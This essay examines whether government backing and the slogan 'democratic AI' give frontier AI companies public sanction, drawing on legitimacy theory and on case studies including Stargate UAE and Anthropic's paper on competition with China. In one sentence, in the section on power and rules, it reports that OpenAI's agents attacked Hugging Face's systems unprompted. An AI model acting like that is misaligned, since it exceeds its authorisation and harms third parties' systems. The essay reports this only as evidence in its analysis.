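# How AI companies use government backing and "democratic AI" to claim public sanction

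## Legitimacy, endorsement and mandate

Frontier developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known. Most now have close ties with the US government. They hold defence contracts, sell chatbots to civilian agencies and open their models to the national laboratories. OpenAI also seeks deals with foreign governments through a programme called OpenAI for Countries. When they announce such deals, the companies tend to speak of serving the public or helping democracies stay ahead of authoritarian rivals. Some use the phrase "democratic AI", meaning AI built in democratic countries or on their values. Critics of this language mostly worry about authority. It is not obvious that having a government as a customer, partner or admirer gives a company the right to decide for everyone else what kind of AI should exist and how soon.

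OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), published on 10 September, is a fairly typical announcement. It sets out a deal with the General Services Administration, the agency that negotiates purchases for much of the federal government. The licence fee falls from $15 per user per month to nothing, usage costs half the standard rate, there is no minimum purchase, and the offer runs for 27 months, to the end of 2028. State, local and tribal governments get the same terms. The closing sentence goes beyond these commercial terms and claims that, by widening access at every level of government, OpenAI "can help turn human potential into public impact" and bring the benefits of AI to communities across America.

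That may well be true. One of the company's examples is Georgia's Department of Revenue, which used to need up to two weeks to digitise a tax form and now needs 15 minutes, and taxpayers presumably benefit. It is less clear how the two halves of the announcement connect. A purchasing agency agreed to a discount without any agreement from the communities mentioned in the last sentence, but a reader may come away thinking that OpenAI does the public's work with the public's approval. The company may only be a supplier praising its goods, or it may mean that having the government as a customer shows it is the right sort of organisation to steer a technology of national importance. The second claim is much bigger and needs a different kind of evidence.

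### Two senses of legitimacy

The German sociologist Max Weber held that a regime is legitimate when the people under it have faith in its authority, whether from tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its legality (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). Organisational researchers later applied the idea to companies. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 1,299 publications and papers and found that most recent research follows Mark Suchman's 1995 definition of legitimacy as a "generalized perception or assumption" that what an entity does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms of its society. This is believed legitimacy, which means that people regard an actor as entitled to do what it does.

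An actor has justified legitimacy when it is entitled to do what it does, whatever people believe. Philosophers disagree about the source of this legitimacy. John Locke thought it came from the consent of the governed. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Philip Pettit separates legitimacy from justice, arguing that a state is illegitimate if it imposes a just order in the wrong way. His distinction also applies to companies, since a good result does not show that a company had the right to bring it about.

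Someone can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. A man in a reflective jacket stands at the entrance to a free beach car park and charges every driver five pounds. The drivers pay because he looks official. He has believed legitimacy but no right to charge. The next summer, the council introduces a parking charge under a by-law and appoints an attendant to collect it. She is entitled to the money, but hardly anyone believes it because the drivers have read about the fraud in the local paper, and they refuse to pay.

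Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is only belief, a good enough publicity campaign can create it, and the communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor. Beetham proposed three tests instead:

- The powerful acquired their power, and use it, under established rules.
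- Beliefs that the powerful and their subordinates share justify those rules. They must agree, roughly, on where authority rightly comes from and on what serves the general interest.
- The subordinates have shown consent through some recognisable act, such as an oath, a contract or a vote.

Beetham wrote as a social scientist and measured power against each society's own standards, so his account differs slightly from the philosophers'. It is still closer to justified legitimacy, because it requires public evidence about rules, reasons and acts, which an opinion poll cannot provide.

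By these tests, OpenAI's closing sentence addresses the general interest but not the source of authority. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes the same distinction for AI as a whole, arguing that people can find a system useful and still ask what right its makers have to set its rules. His evidence is social media, where platforms gave far more people the means to speak but still faced a crisis of trust over why a handful of firms should set the terms.

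If frontier developers merely sell a product, the ordinary right to trade covers them as it covers a bakery, and they need no public mandate, whether or not the government is a customer. Abiri argues that AI systems already govern when they rank speech, filter job applicants and triage claims, so the firms that write their rules hold a kind of public authority without the usual public authorisation. This argument is more convincing for those uses than for others, such as drafting an email. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues instead from scale. Past a certain stage of development, a private company would be making decisions that could affect humanity as a whole, with little guarantee of sharing the benefits. Anyone who accepts that forecast cannot treat a frontier developer as an ordinary seller.

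### Borrowed legitimacy

Organisations can gain believed legitimacy by association. People don't have time to examine every organisation they deal with, and Deephouse and colleagues note that they often accept one because an influential body, such as a state agency, has recently approved it. Among non-profit organisations in Toronto, those with endorsements and formal ties to other bodies survived at higher rates. Other researchers describe a "legitimacy spillover", in which the public judges an unfamiliar scheme by its feelings about the organisations affiliated with it. Dowling and Pfeffer's *Organizational Legitimacy* (1975) lists charitable gifts, the choice of board members and the wording of annual reports among the ways organisations seek acceptance.

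Borrowed legitimacy is the acceptance an actor gains by pointing to its ties with a body people already see as legitimate. Suppose the man at the beach once sold the council its ticket machines and now wears a jacket that reads "Working with your council". The slogan is true, but he still has no right to the five pounds.

A company can honestly cite government backing if the state examined the thing for which the company wants credit. Similarly, a diner can sensibly rely on a restaurant's hygiene certificate because an inspector looked at the kitchen.

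Beetham noticed that an act of consent binds those who take part, even if they do so purely out of self-interest, and that the powerful can then show it to third parties as confirmation of their position. A company does something close to this when it issues a press release about a government contract. But Beetham had in mind the consent of people subject to the power in question. An agency that buys software is a customer, and its signature commits it to the contract. That signature can stand in for the consent of the people whom AI will affect only if the agency had the power to speak for them on that subject.

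### Five things a state can do for a company

"Government support" covers at least five kinds of act: a state can permit, buy, partner, promote or authorise. They confer very different rights.

Permitting an activity means only not interfering with it. A US company may train and release a new model without a federal licence, and Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody in the federal government seems willing to stop Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, from choosing which risks the world should run. The company is legally free to go ahead, but this doesn't entitle it to anyone's approval, and legislators can end that freedom by passing a statute.

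A government purchase entitles the company to payment on the contract's terms. Under the September 2026 deal, OpenAI can charge agencies half price for what they use, but the deal has no minimum, so they may use nothing. The Defense Department's 2025 awards to OpenAI and Anthropic were larger purchases, with ceilings of $200 million each. When Anthropic announced its award, it also said that democracies must keep their technological lead to protect against authoritarian misuse. The award is not evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true.

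A government partnership often implies less endorsement than a government purchase does. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, to advance the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), the signatories had either expressed interest or already had relevant projects with the department, which hoped to add more. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and coordinating, with projects left to later agreements. By July 2026 OpenAI was using grander language. Its *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) promised about 2,000 Genesis researchers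 $4 million worth of access to its coding tool, and described turning AI "from tool to national strategic scientific infrastructure". OpenAI is the donor in that part of the arrangement, and the description of its product as strategic infrastructure is its own.

Government promotion of a company can look like a grant of power. At a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment on safety controls. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that under the commitment each company's own board oversees the audits, and that no public body will receive reports or be able to punish a breach. He concludes that self-regulation has become state policy. That seems right as a description of the politics, but the companies could already police themselves, and the commitment gave them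 prestige without any new legal power.

Authorisation is different in kind, because a body with the power to grant a permission has granted one. OpenAI's page for public-sector customers lists an accreditation at the "Moderate" level of FedRAMP, the federal scheme for clearing cloud services for government use. This lets agencies use OpenAI's products with their internal data for civilian work. The permission concerns the security of a service and has no bearing on which model OpenAI should build next, or when.

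An endorsement is a public expression of support that gives its recipient no new rights or powers. The White House lunch is a clear example, and purchases and partnerships often serve as endorsements in addition to creating contractual rights. An authorisation is a right to act within stated limits, given by a body with the power to grant it. A mandate is an authorisation that comes from the public or its representatives through a recognised democratic procedure.

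Officials use "mandate" loosely. When the Genesis agreements came out, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke of delivering on "President Trump's mandate" to bring companies, universities and agencies into the programme. He meant an instruction from the president to his officials. A president may also have a mandate from the voters, but neither kind of mandate passes to the 24 organisations that signed up.

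### From state support to public sanction

Put in order, the reasoning that would carry a company from government backing to public approval has four steps:

1. An elected government supports frontier AI development.
2. An elected government's support expresses the public's will.
3. That support covers the companies' own decisions about what to build and how fast.
4. So those decisions have public sanction.

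The argument's weak point is that it uses "support" in two senses. Step 1 is easy to establish for the present US administration if "support" includes permitting, buying, partnering and promoting. Step 3 requires something much narrower, an authorisation that covers the choice of models and the pace of development, and none of the acts described above grants one. Proving step 1 in the broad sense therefore doesn't establish step 3.

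Even when a government deliberately chooses not to interfere with AI companies, the companies still make the choices and are responsible for them. A defender might argue that the government accepts what the companies are doing, because it knows about it, could try to stop it, and instead buys from them and praises them. This argument has some force, because the restraint is deliberate. The U.S. Department of Energy presented its agreements as building on an executive order about removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

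Step 2 is persuasive in a representative system. Officials act for the public every day without a referendum on each contract, and if their acts never expressed the public's will, no government purchase would have any democratic standing. But the argument is harder to extend from what officials do to what their suppliers do. It also covers only the public those officials represent, not people in other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* raises the same worry about national projects as about corporate ones, since one country would be making decisions for everybody.

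*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) raises another objection to step 3. It credits Anthropic with transparency for publishing a long "constitution" that describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have, but denies that transparency amounts to democratic authorisation. Abiri sees a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to settle the principles that govern how AI behaves. If that is right, nobody could have given the companies the permission that step 3 assumes. This may be too strong for the United States, where Congress could presumably create such a body, but Congress has so far not done so, and the companies would still have had no such body to get permission from.

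The conclusion is also ambiguous. If "public sanction" means believed legitimacy, step 4 could be true even though the argument fails, because people may have extended the government's prestige to the company. Surveys could settle whether they have. If it means justified legitimacy, the steps of the argument have to hold.

Companies rarely state step 4, and their leaders sometimes deny it. When Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026 he wrote that a constant theme of his essays is the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) objects that nobody voted for the race to build machines that replace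 people, though this criticizes what Anthropic does more than what Amodei claims. Altman said in August 2026 that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" (TechRadar). In a later interview, which Austin quotes, he said the world should accept some bad things happening in return for the technology's benefits. The two remarks are compatible if people get to decide whether to accept that trade-off.

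The four-step argument is a reconstruction, so it is fair to check it against a company's actual words each time. Companies usually state only parts of it. When OpenAI launched its public-sector business in *Introducing OpenAI for Government* (2025), it spoke of deploying its tools "in service of the public good" and named a Defense Department pilot as the first partnership. That amounts to step 1 with a hint of step 2, and readers may or may not infer the rest. An innocent explanation is that press offices like warm language. A company that makes fire engines also serves the public good, and nobody suspects it of claiming a mandate. Suspicion becomes reasonable when a company offers the state's backing as its answer to Cooper's question.

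## What companies mean by "democratic AI"

"Democratic AI" is mostly OpenAI's phrase, and Altman set out the idea most fully in a Washington Post article in July 2024. As Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024), Altman thought the world had to choose between two futures. In one, the United States and its allies build AI that spreads its benefits and opens access to it. In the other, nations or movements that "don't share our values" use AI to strengthen their hold on power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He called for a US-led coalition that would tighten security to protect its lead, build far more data centres and power plants, agree rules on exports and foreign investment, and find ways for the world to set norms for AI. One of his models for setting those norms was ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names.

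Altman granted that "identifying the right decision-making body is important". But he said the "bottom line" was that democratic AI had the lead because the American political system had empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics to innovate. "Democratic" here describes the country where the companies work, and doesn't mean that the public chooses what they build.

In May 2025 OpenAI made "democratic AI" part of a commercial offer. In *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI (2025) proposed to help governments build data centres in their own countries, supply their citizens with a customised ChatGPT and start national funds for new companies. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had announced with President Trump that January. OpenAI defined democratic AI as AI developed and used in ways that protect "long-standing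 democratic principles", and said that working closely with the US government was the best way to advance it. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* reported a remark by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, that the world would soon have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. It also noted that people in the US and elsewhere disagree considerably about what "democratic AI" means.

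Altman was still making the same case two years after the article. Stan's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (2026) traces it from the Washington Post to his appearances before Congress. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman by then also wanted government, rather than any one company, to decide whether to slow AI down.

### OpenAI's three examples

OpenAI illustrated its 2025 definition with three democratic principles. The first is "the freedom for people to choose how they work with and direct AI". A history teacher has this freedom if she can ask ChatGPT for a quiz at whatever level she likes, or close it and write the quiz herself. But this freedom covers only her own use and gives her no say in which model OpenAI trains next or when it comes out.

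Governments may limit even a person's freedom as a user of AI. OpenAI promised its partners AI "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country", which borrows Lincoln's line about the people but replaces them with a country's needs. The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* objected that OpenAI had not explained who would define local values. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) partly answers this objection. It says localisation may change a model's language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the reply must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. Users can then look for it elsewhere, but ChatGPT still omits it, and in a country without free elections they can't vote out the people who wrote the law.

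OpenAI's next example is "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". The company has since given more detail in its principles for national security partnerships, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without proper human judgement, and uses that evade legal oversight. OpenAI can suspend or end a partnership that goes wrong.

OpenAI will not support "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring of a population, but a ruler who controls the legislature can authorise almost anything. OpenAI's bans on retaliating against people for exercising their rights, and on using inferred traits to disadvantage them, are harder to evade. The same document states that "OpenAI is not elected", but OpenAI interprets all these rules itself. It compares its past decisions to case law and plans to share them "with the company". The supplier's promise may be a good one,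 but citizens have no court in which to enforce it.

The last example, "a free market that ensures free competition", has the weakest connection to democracy. Autocracies can have competitive markets, and many democracies have nationalised their railways. The day after the launch, Altman told a Senate committee that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from chips to applications. Even if he hoped to win that position through fair competition, the competition isn't entirely free, because the US government controls exports of the technology and works with OpenAI to settle where the company's products can go. More importantly, a free market lets a company's owners and managers decide what to make, so this principle, if anything, counts against letting the public decide.

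### Four senses of the phrase

OpenAI and its critics use "democratic AI" in at least four senses:

- **Built in a democracy.** This concerns where the developer works and whose laws bind it. In a security paper that followed the launch of OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI set itself the aim of promoting "U.S.-built democratic AI".
- **Embodying democratic values.** This concerns how the AI behaves and what its users may do with it. OpenAI's definition belongs mainly here, as do its rules on surveillance and localisation.
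- **Widely available.** This concerns who can use the AI. When OpenAI released models that anyone can download and run, OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) spoke of "democratizing access to AI across industries, communities, and countries globally".
- **Governed by democratic decision.** This concerns who decides what companies build, how it behaves and when they release it.

OpenAI satisfies the first sense, since it is an American company that trains its models under American law. It can also fairly claim wide availability. Its record on democratic values is mixed and depends partly on how it applies its own rules. On democratic decision, it has offered mostly aims. In 2025 it said it was "excited to collaborate on future directions for global democratic input". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that key decisions about AI should be made "via democratic processes" and not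 by AI labs alone. He did not say which body would make these decisions or how the labs would hand them over.

That June, OpenAI (2026) restated the principle in its public policy agenda but left out the sentence on democratic processes. The omission may not be significant, because OpenAI shortened all five of Altman's principles in the agenda. OpenAI also asked Congress to require evaluations of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body for AI testing. That is a more concrete step towards public oversight than anything in the April text, although requiring evaluations would not necessarily give the center the power to stop a release.

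Only democratic decision-making is directly relevant to whether a company has a public mandate. Suppose a private water company is based in a democracy, respects its customers' privacy and supplies every house in the valley. If it starts adding fluoride to the water, none of these facts shows whether the residents agreed to it. To find out, we would look for a vote, or for a decision by a council or regulator with power over the water supply.

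OpenAI could point out that a company in a democracy is subject to laws that voters can change. This is a real advantage over an AI developer that answers to a dictator. Democratic values help too, because people can't govern anything unless they can speak freely. But these laws and values only give the public a chance to decide, and the residents of the valley may have had the same chance and never used it. A fair vote can also approve something that violates democratic values.

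### Three hard cases

OpenAI's first partner country was the United Arab Emirates, which the US State Department classifies as authoritarian, according to The Preamble. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* nevertheless described the programme as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". Axios's *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported plans for a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. The research group Epoch AI expected the first 200 megawatts to be running by December 2026. The AI company G42 leads the work, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). The president's brother, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls G42 and also serves as the country's national-security adviser.

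The strongest case for calling the project democratic is that it would make AI widely available. OpenAI said the UAE would become the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *UAE signs partnership with OpenAI for nationwide ChatGPT access*. Axios reported that the entire population would get ChatGPT Plus subscriptions, which is more than OpenAI promised in that statement. Either way, many people would get a useful tool.

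The deal is harder to defend as an expression of democratic values. The Preamble reports that the Emirati state already uses facial recognition and tools for monitoring activists, and that executives on the project spoke of leaving out "culturally or religiously sensitive" material. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told the magazine that "you can't conflate governments and humans". OpenAI's customer in Abu Dhabi is the government, and OpenAI singles out governments as the danger in its own definition. This evidence concerns risk, and The Preamble gives no instance of Emirati officials using OpenAI's systems against anyone. OpenAI published its localisation rules after the magazine had asked for clearer limits.

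Stargate UAE was not democratically decided on the Emirati side. The sheikhs who approved it don't have to face voters, as Estonia's government eventually must after agreeing to pilot a localised ChatGPT for its students. Even if an elected government's support always expresses the public's will, that reasoning doesn't apply to Abu Dhabi.

OpenAI did have the support of one elected government. It coordinated the project with Washington and thanked President Trump "for his support in making it possible", according to Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE*. American voters can hold their president to account for the deal, but they can't consent for the people the Emirati government watches. In its national security principles, OpenAI concedes that some important US partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For those partners, it says,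 strategic alignment may matter but should not settle the question by itself. This candid admission makes it harder to use the phrase "democratic AI" for every country on the list.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems for surveillance or policing. Four come from countries that hold competitive elections: Flock Safety's number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, the Dutch system SlimmeCheck, and Israel's Lavender. The other two are China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. The paper follows each system through ten stages, from the first idea and the public justification to oversight and current use.

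Sania and colleagues expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to vary significantly with the type of regime, but they found them in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. Police used administrative data that governments had pooled, officials ignored the human checks meant to restrain the systems, and developers encoded traits that identified vulnerable groups. The researchers chose six systems that already raised these concerns, so the comparison can't show how common the features are, and none of the six is a general-purpose chatbot. But it refutes the idea that building AI in a democracy is enough to give it democratic values.

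A company can also satisfy every sense of "democratic AI" except democratic decision. A frontier developer in California could protect its users' privacy, give its chatbot away and still decide by itself when to release its next model. For most of the time OpenAI has used the phrase, American frontier developers made release decisions in roughly this way.

Public officials gained some influence over model releases in the summer of 2026. OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, as Kahn reported in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (2026). The government had also placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, and removed them within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to Kahn's *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (2026). These officials answer to an elected president, so their intervention gives the public some indirect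 control.

This is still limited control. OpenAI acted on a request about who could use a finished model, which the company had already chosen to build. In early August the administration was still preparing a formal review process, but it was to be voluntary, so a company could decline a review and keep the final decision.

### What power companies have given the public

Some frontier developers have asked members of the public to help with decisions about AI. In 2023 OpenAI's "Democratic inputs to AI" programme funded ten teams to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI's behaviour. One sample question was when an AI system should criticise public figures. In its call for proposals, quoted in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, OpenAI described a democratic process as one in which a representative group would discuss a question and "ultimately decide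 on an outcome". But it did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now".

Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI with an organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project. A roughly representative sample of Americans proposed and rated principles for a chatbot. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some principles and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the principles to train a model it released to customers. Anthropic therefore decided how much influence the participants had on a real product.

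The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, complains that the organisers told participants too little. It cites principles such as "AI should be more convenient" as a sign that people did not understand the task or the limits of language models. It also objects that the public's list informed only part of the model's training, so participants had to accept the rest of the model as given.

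*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare such schemes. It defines democratic AI as AI whose development, alignment and governance are substantively influenced or directly controlled by democratic systems, and explicitly distinguishes this from making AI open and accessible. Its "Democracy Levels" are modeled on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, but power passes from a company or regulator to a democratic process rather than from a driver to a computer.

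| Level | What the process does | Company example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the company decides alone | – |
| L1 | Gives advice, which the company interprets as it wishes | Collective Constitutional AI; Meta's Community Forums |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a method fixed beforehand | – |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision within its remit | – |
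| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition arises | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts |
| L5 | Also controls when and how democratic processes take place | – |

By this measure Anthropic's project "arguably" moved from L0 to L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them. OpenAI's grants were advisory, so they seem to belong at L1 at best.

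The level alone doesn't make a process democratic, and letting a badly run panel make a binding decision could be worse than asking it for advice. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on whether a post stays up, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only inform the company's choices. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants are well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the company can legally bind itself to the outcome.

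The choice of subject matters as much as the level. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for a democratic process is stronger when a decision burdens outsiders who can't easily opt out, and when its effects are large enough to justify the trouble. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. OpenAI and Anthropic instead asked the public how a chatbot should behave. Programmable Mutter observes that the labs tend to find such questions a nuisance, while questions about who decides on new versions and who gets the money are not up for discussion.

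Even a binding panel might not supply a mandate. Programmable Mutter draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who argued that a body which merely resembles the public gives information about it. The public did not appoint the panel's members and can't dismiss them, so it has neither authorised them nor held them to account. A company can give the panel its own power to decide, but not the public's permission, which the company never had. The objection would be much weaker if a legislature created a similar panel and gave it legal powers.

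Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, give practical reasons for testing democratic methods in industry first and bringing them into government later. Governments can be slow or undemocratic, AI crosses borders, and companies are closer to the details, so starting in industry may be quicker. This is a good reason to run the experiments, and an L3 process for model releases would give the public far more power than it has now. A company that ran one could fairly say it had given up some control, but it would need a further argument to claim that it spoke for the public.

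### The case for values and access

OpenAI's best reply is that public control isn't the only worthwhile goal. Its *Built for broad benefit* argues that technology can either concentrate power or broaden it, and that the company can help broaden it by making AI available to everyone. OpenAI's strongest evidence is the open-weight models it released in August 2025, which anyone can run and adapt on their own machines. OpenAI can't take back or reprice downloaded copies, so the release moves some power to users even though nobody voted on it.

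Ovadya and colleagues accept much of this. They think individuals should ideally make most decisions about their own use of AI, with collective decisions reserved mainly for effects on other people and society. On that view, OpenAI has a good defence when the teacher writes her quiz, but a weaker one when it releases a model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers, since the patients are not OpenAI's users and can't opt out.

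Access also has limits as a way to spread power. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that Altman contrasts control by a few companies with AI in the hands of users, without mentioning a range of competing providers. A person who relies on ChatGPT still depends on OpenAI for its price, rules and next version. Users of open-weight models avoid most of this dependence, but OpenAI has not released its most capable models with open weights.

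The critics doubt OpenAI's commitment to democratic values as well as its authority. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, asks how closeness to the US government can advance democracy when American democracy is in trouble. He quotes Marietje Schaake, a Stanford scholar and former member of the European Parliament, who thinks US technology companies that support the Trump administration are helping to undo an international order based on law. Hendrix concludes that OpenAI may betray its advertised principles in order to expand.

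Schaake's charge depends on a view of the administration that its supporters would reject, but a narrower version of Hendrix's point does not. If partnership with Washington makes AI democratic, the label depends on who holds office there, and OpenAI would have to keep using it under a government that abused the technology. Hendrix also quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, who warned that partnerships with states raise hard questions about protecting human rights from government demands. Ten days after his article appeared, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE.

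OpenAI's later rules on surveillance and localisation respond to Bogen's worry. If the company enforces them, they will make its products better for users, but they won't give users control over any decision. Altman also distinguishes access from public control in his April 2026 principles, where he asks for democratic processes "in addition to giving everyone access to AI".

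## The argument that democracies must lead

Altman's 2024 choice between two futures rests on an argument that other frontier developers make too. Very powerful AI is coming, some country will lead in it, and the world will be better off if that country is a democracy. Companies use this leadership argument to explain why they are hurrying to build something they themselves describe as dangerous. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

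1. Powerful AI will shift the balance of power between countries.
2. The countries that lead in AI will set the rules for it.
3. Authoritarian leadership in AI would be far worse than democratic leadership.
4. Only fast development by private companies in democracies can prevent authoritarian leadership.
5. So that development is justified.

Companies usually state only part of this argument. Anthropic has come closest to stating all of it, in a paper on competition with China that it published on 14 May 2026.

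### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for the next two years. In one, the US government tightens its controls on chip exports, stops Chinese developers from copying American models and promotes American AI at home and abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. In the other, Washington leaves the loopholes open, so Chinese models trail by only a few months and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer markets.

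Most of the evidence concerns compute, meaning the advanced chips that developers need to train and run their models. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Yet in May the best American models were only "at least several months" ahead. Anthropic blames smuggling, foreign data centres and "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on answers from another developer's model. US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company can legally rent chips in Southeast Asia that it can't buy at home.

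The lead of 12 to 24 months is a forecast of what might happen if Congress and the administration act. Anthropic's three recommendations are that governments close the loopholes, deter distillation and support exports of American AI, and none of them requires an American company to build its next model sooner.

Anthropic expects the political systems that produce the most advanced AI to shape the rules for it, and those rules to affect whose interests the technology serves. It says the responsibility for shaping the rules "should rest with democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes". The sentence compares two kinds of government and doesn't mention companies. Read literally, it gives the responsibility to Congress and the president rather than to Anthropic. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worried that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully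 to either governments or companies, and he wanted checks on both.

Google has used the same premises to explain what kinds of AI work it would now consider, rather than how fast it would go. In February 2025 it revised its AI principles and dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Both the promise and the decision to drop it were Google's own. In the post announcing the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

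Amodei's version has changed over the year. In January 2026, according to Semafor, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In June he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips, deny them to adversaries and defend one another. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. This version is more demanding than Google's because siding with the democracies would not be enough for a country to join.

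The argument has supporters outside the companies, though some have links to them. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to work "very hard with allies to secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. One of the four authors, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google, and Amodei thanked two of the others for comments on his June essay.

### Power and rules

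Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A country could assign 10 million of them to military strategy, 10 million to weapons research and 10 million to intelligence work. He thinks a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

The best evidence for a shift in power comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A government that got such a model first could use it to find security flaws in other countries' systems.

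Anthropic says a regime could deploy new military capabilities "in weeks, not years". The political scientist Jeff Ding disputes this in his ChinAI reply, *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly through economies and armies. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and it mainly affected communications, transport and logistics rather than weapons. He expects AI to need similar adjustments. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand spent every Friday for a time cleaning up the AI's poor work.

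In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a country is supposed to lead in. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories, hospitals and phones. A country whose models score well on benchmarks still needs minerals, factories and trained crews to build and operate drones.

Ding wrote his reply in late May. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. An attacker can use software like this without reorganising an army, so Ding's objection is weak in computer security, though much stronger for drones and factories. AI will probably shift power between countries, but it may do so much faster in some fields than in others.

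The claim that leaders set the rules is weaker. Anthropic fears that cheap Chinese models and data centres would give Beijing influence over the markets that adopt them. Ding compares this with the American belief that the internet would spread democracy. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and he sees no reason to expect Chinese technology to be better at spreading authoritarianism. He also points out that Perplexity, an American company, retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to remove its censorship before offering it to customers.

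A country that leads in AI has a better chance of writing rules that others will follow, but leading doesn't ensure that it will write them. The United States already leads, yet in June Amodei was still asking for a law that would require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block dangerous ones.

### How bad an authoritarian lead would be

The danger of authoritarian leadership is the best supported of the four premises. Repressive governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch, report on and arrest everyone else, and Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove that need. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring. Ding rejects most of Anthropic's paper but shares its concern about surveillance.

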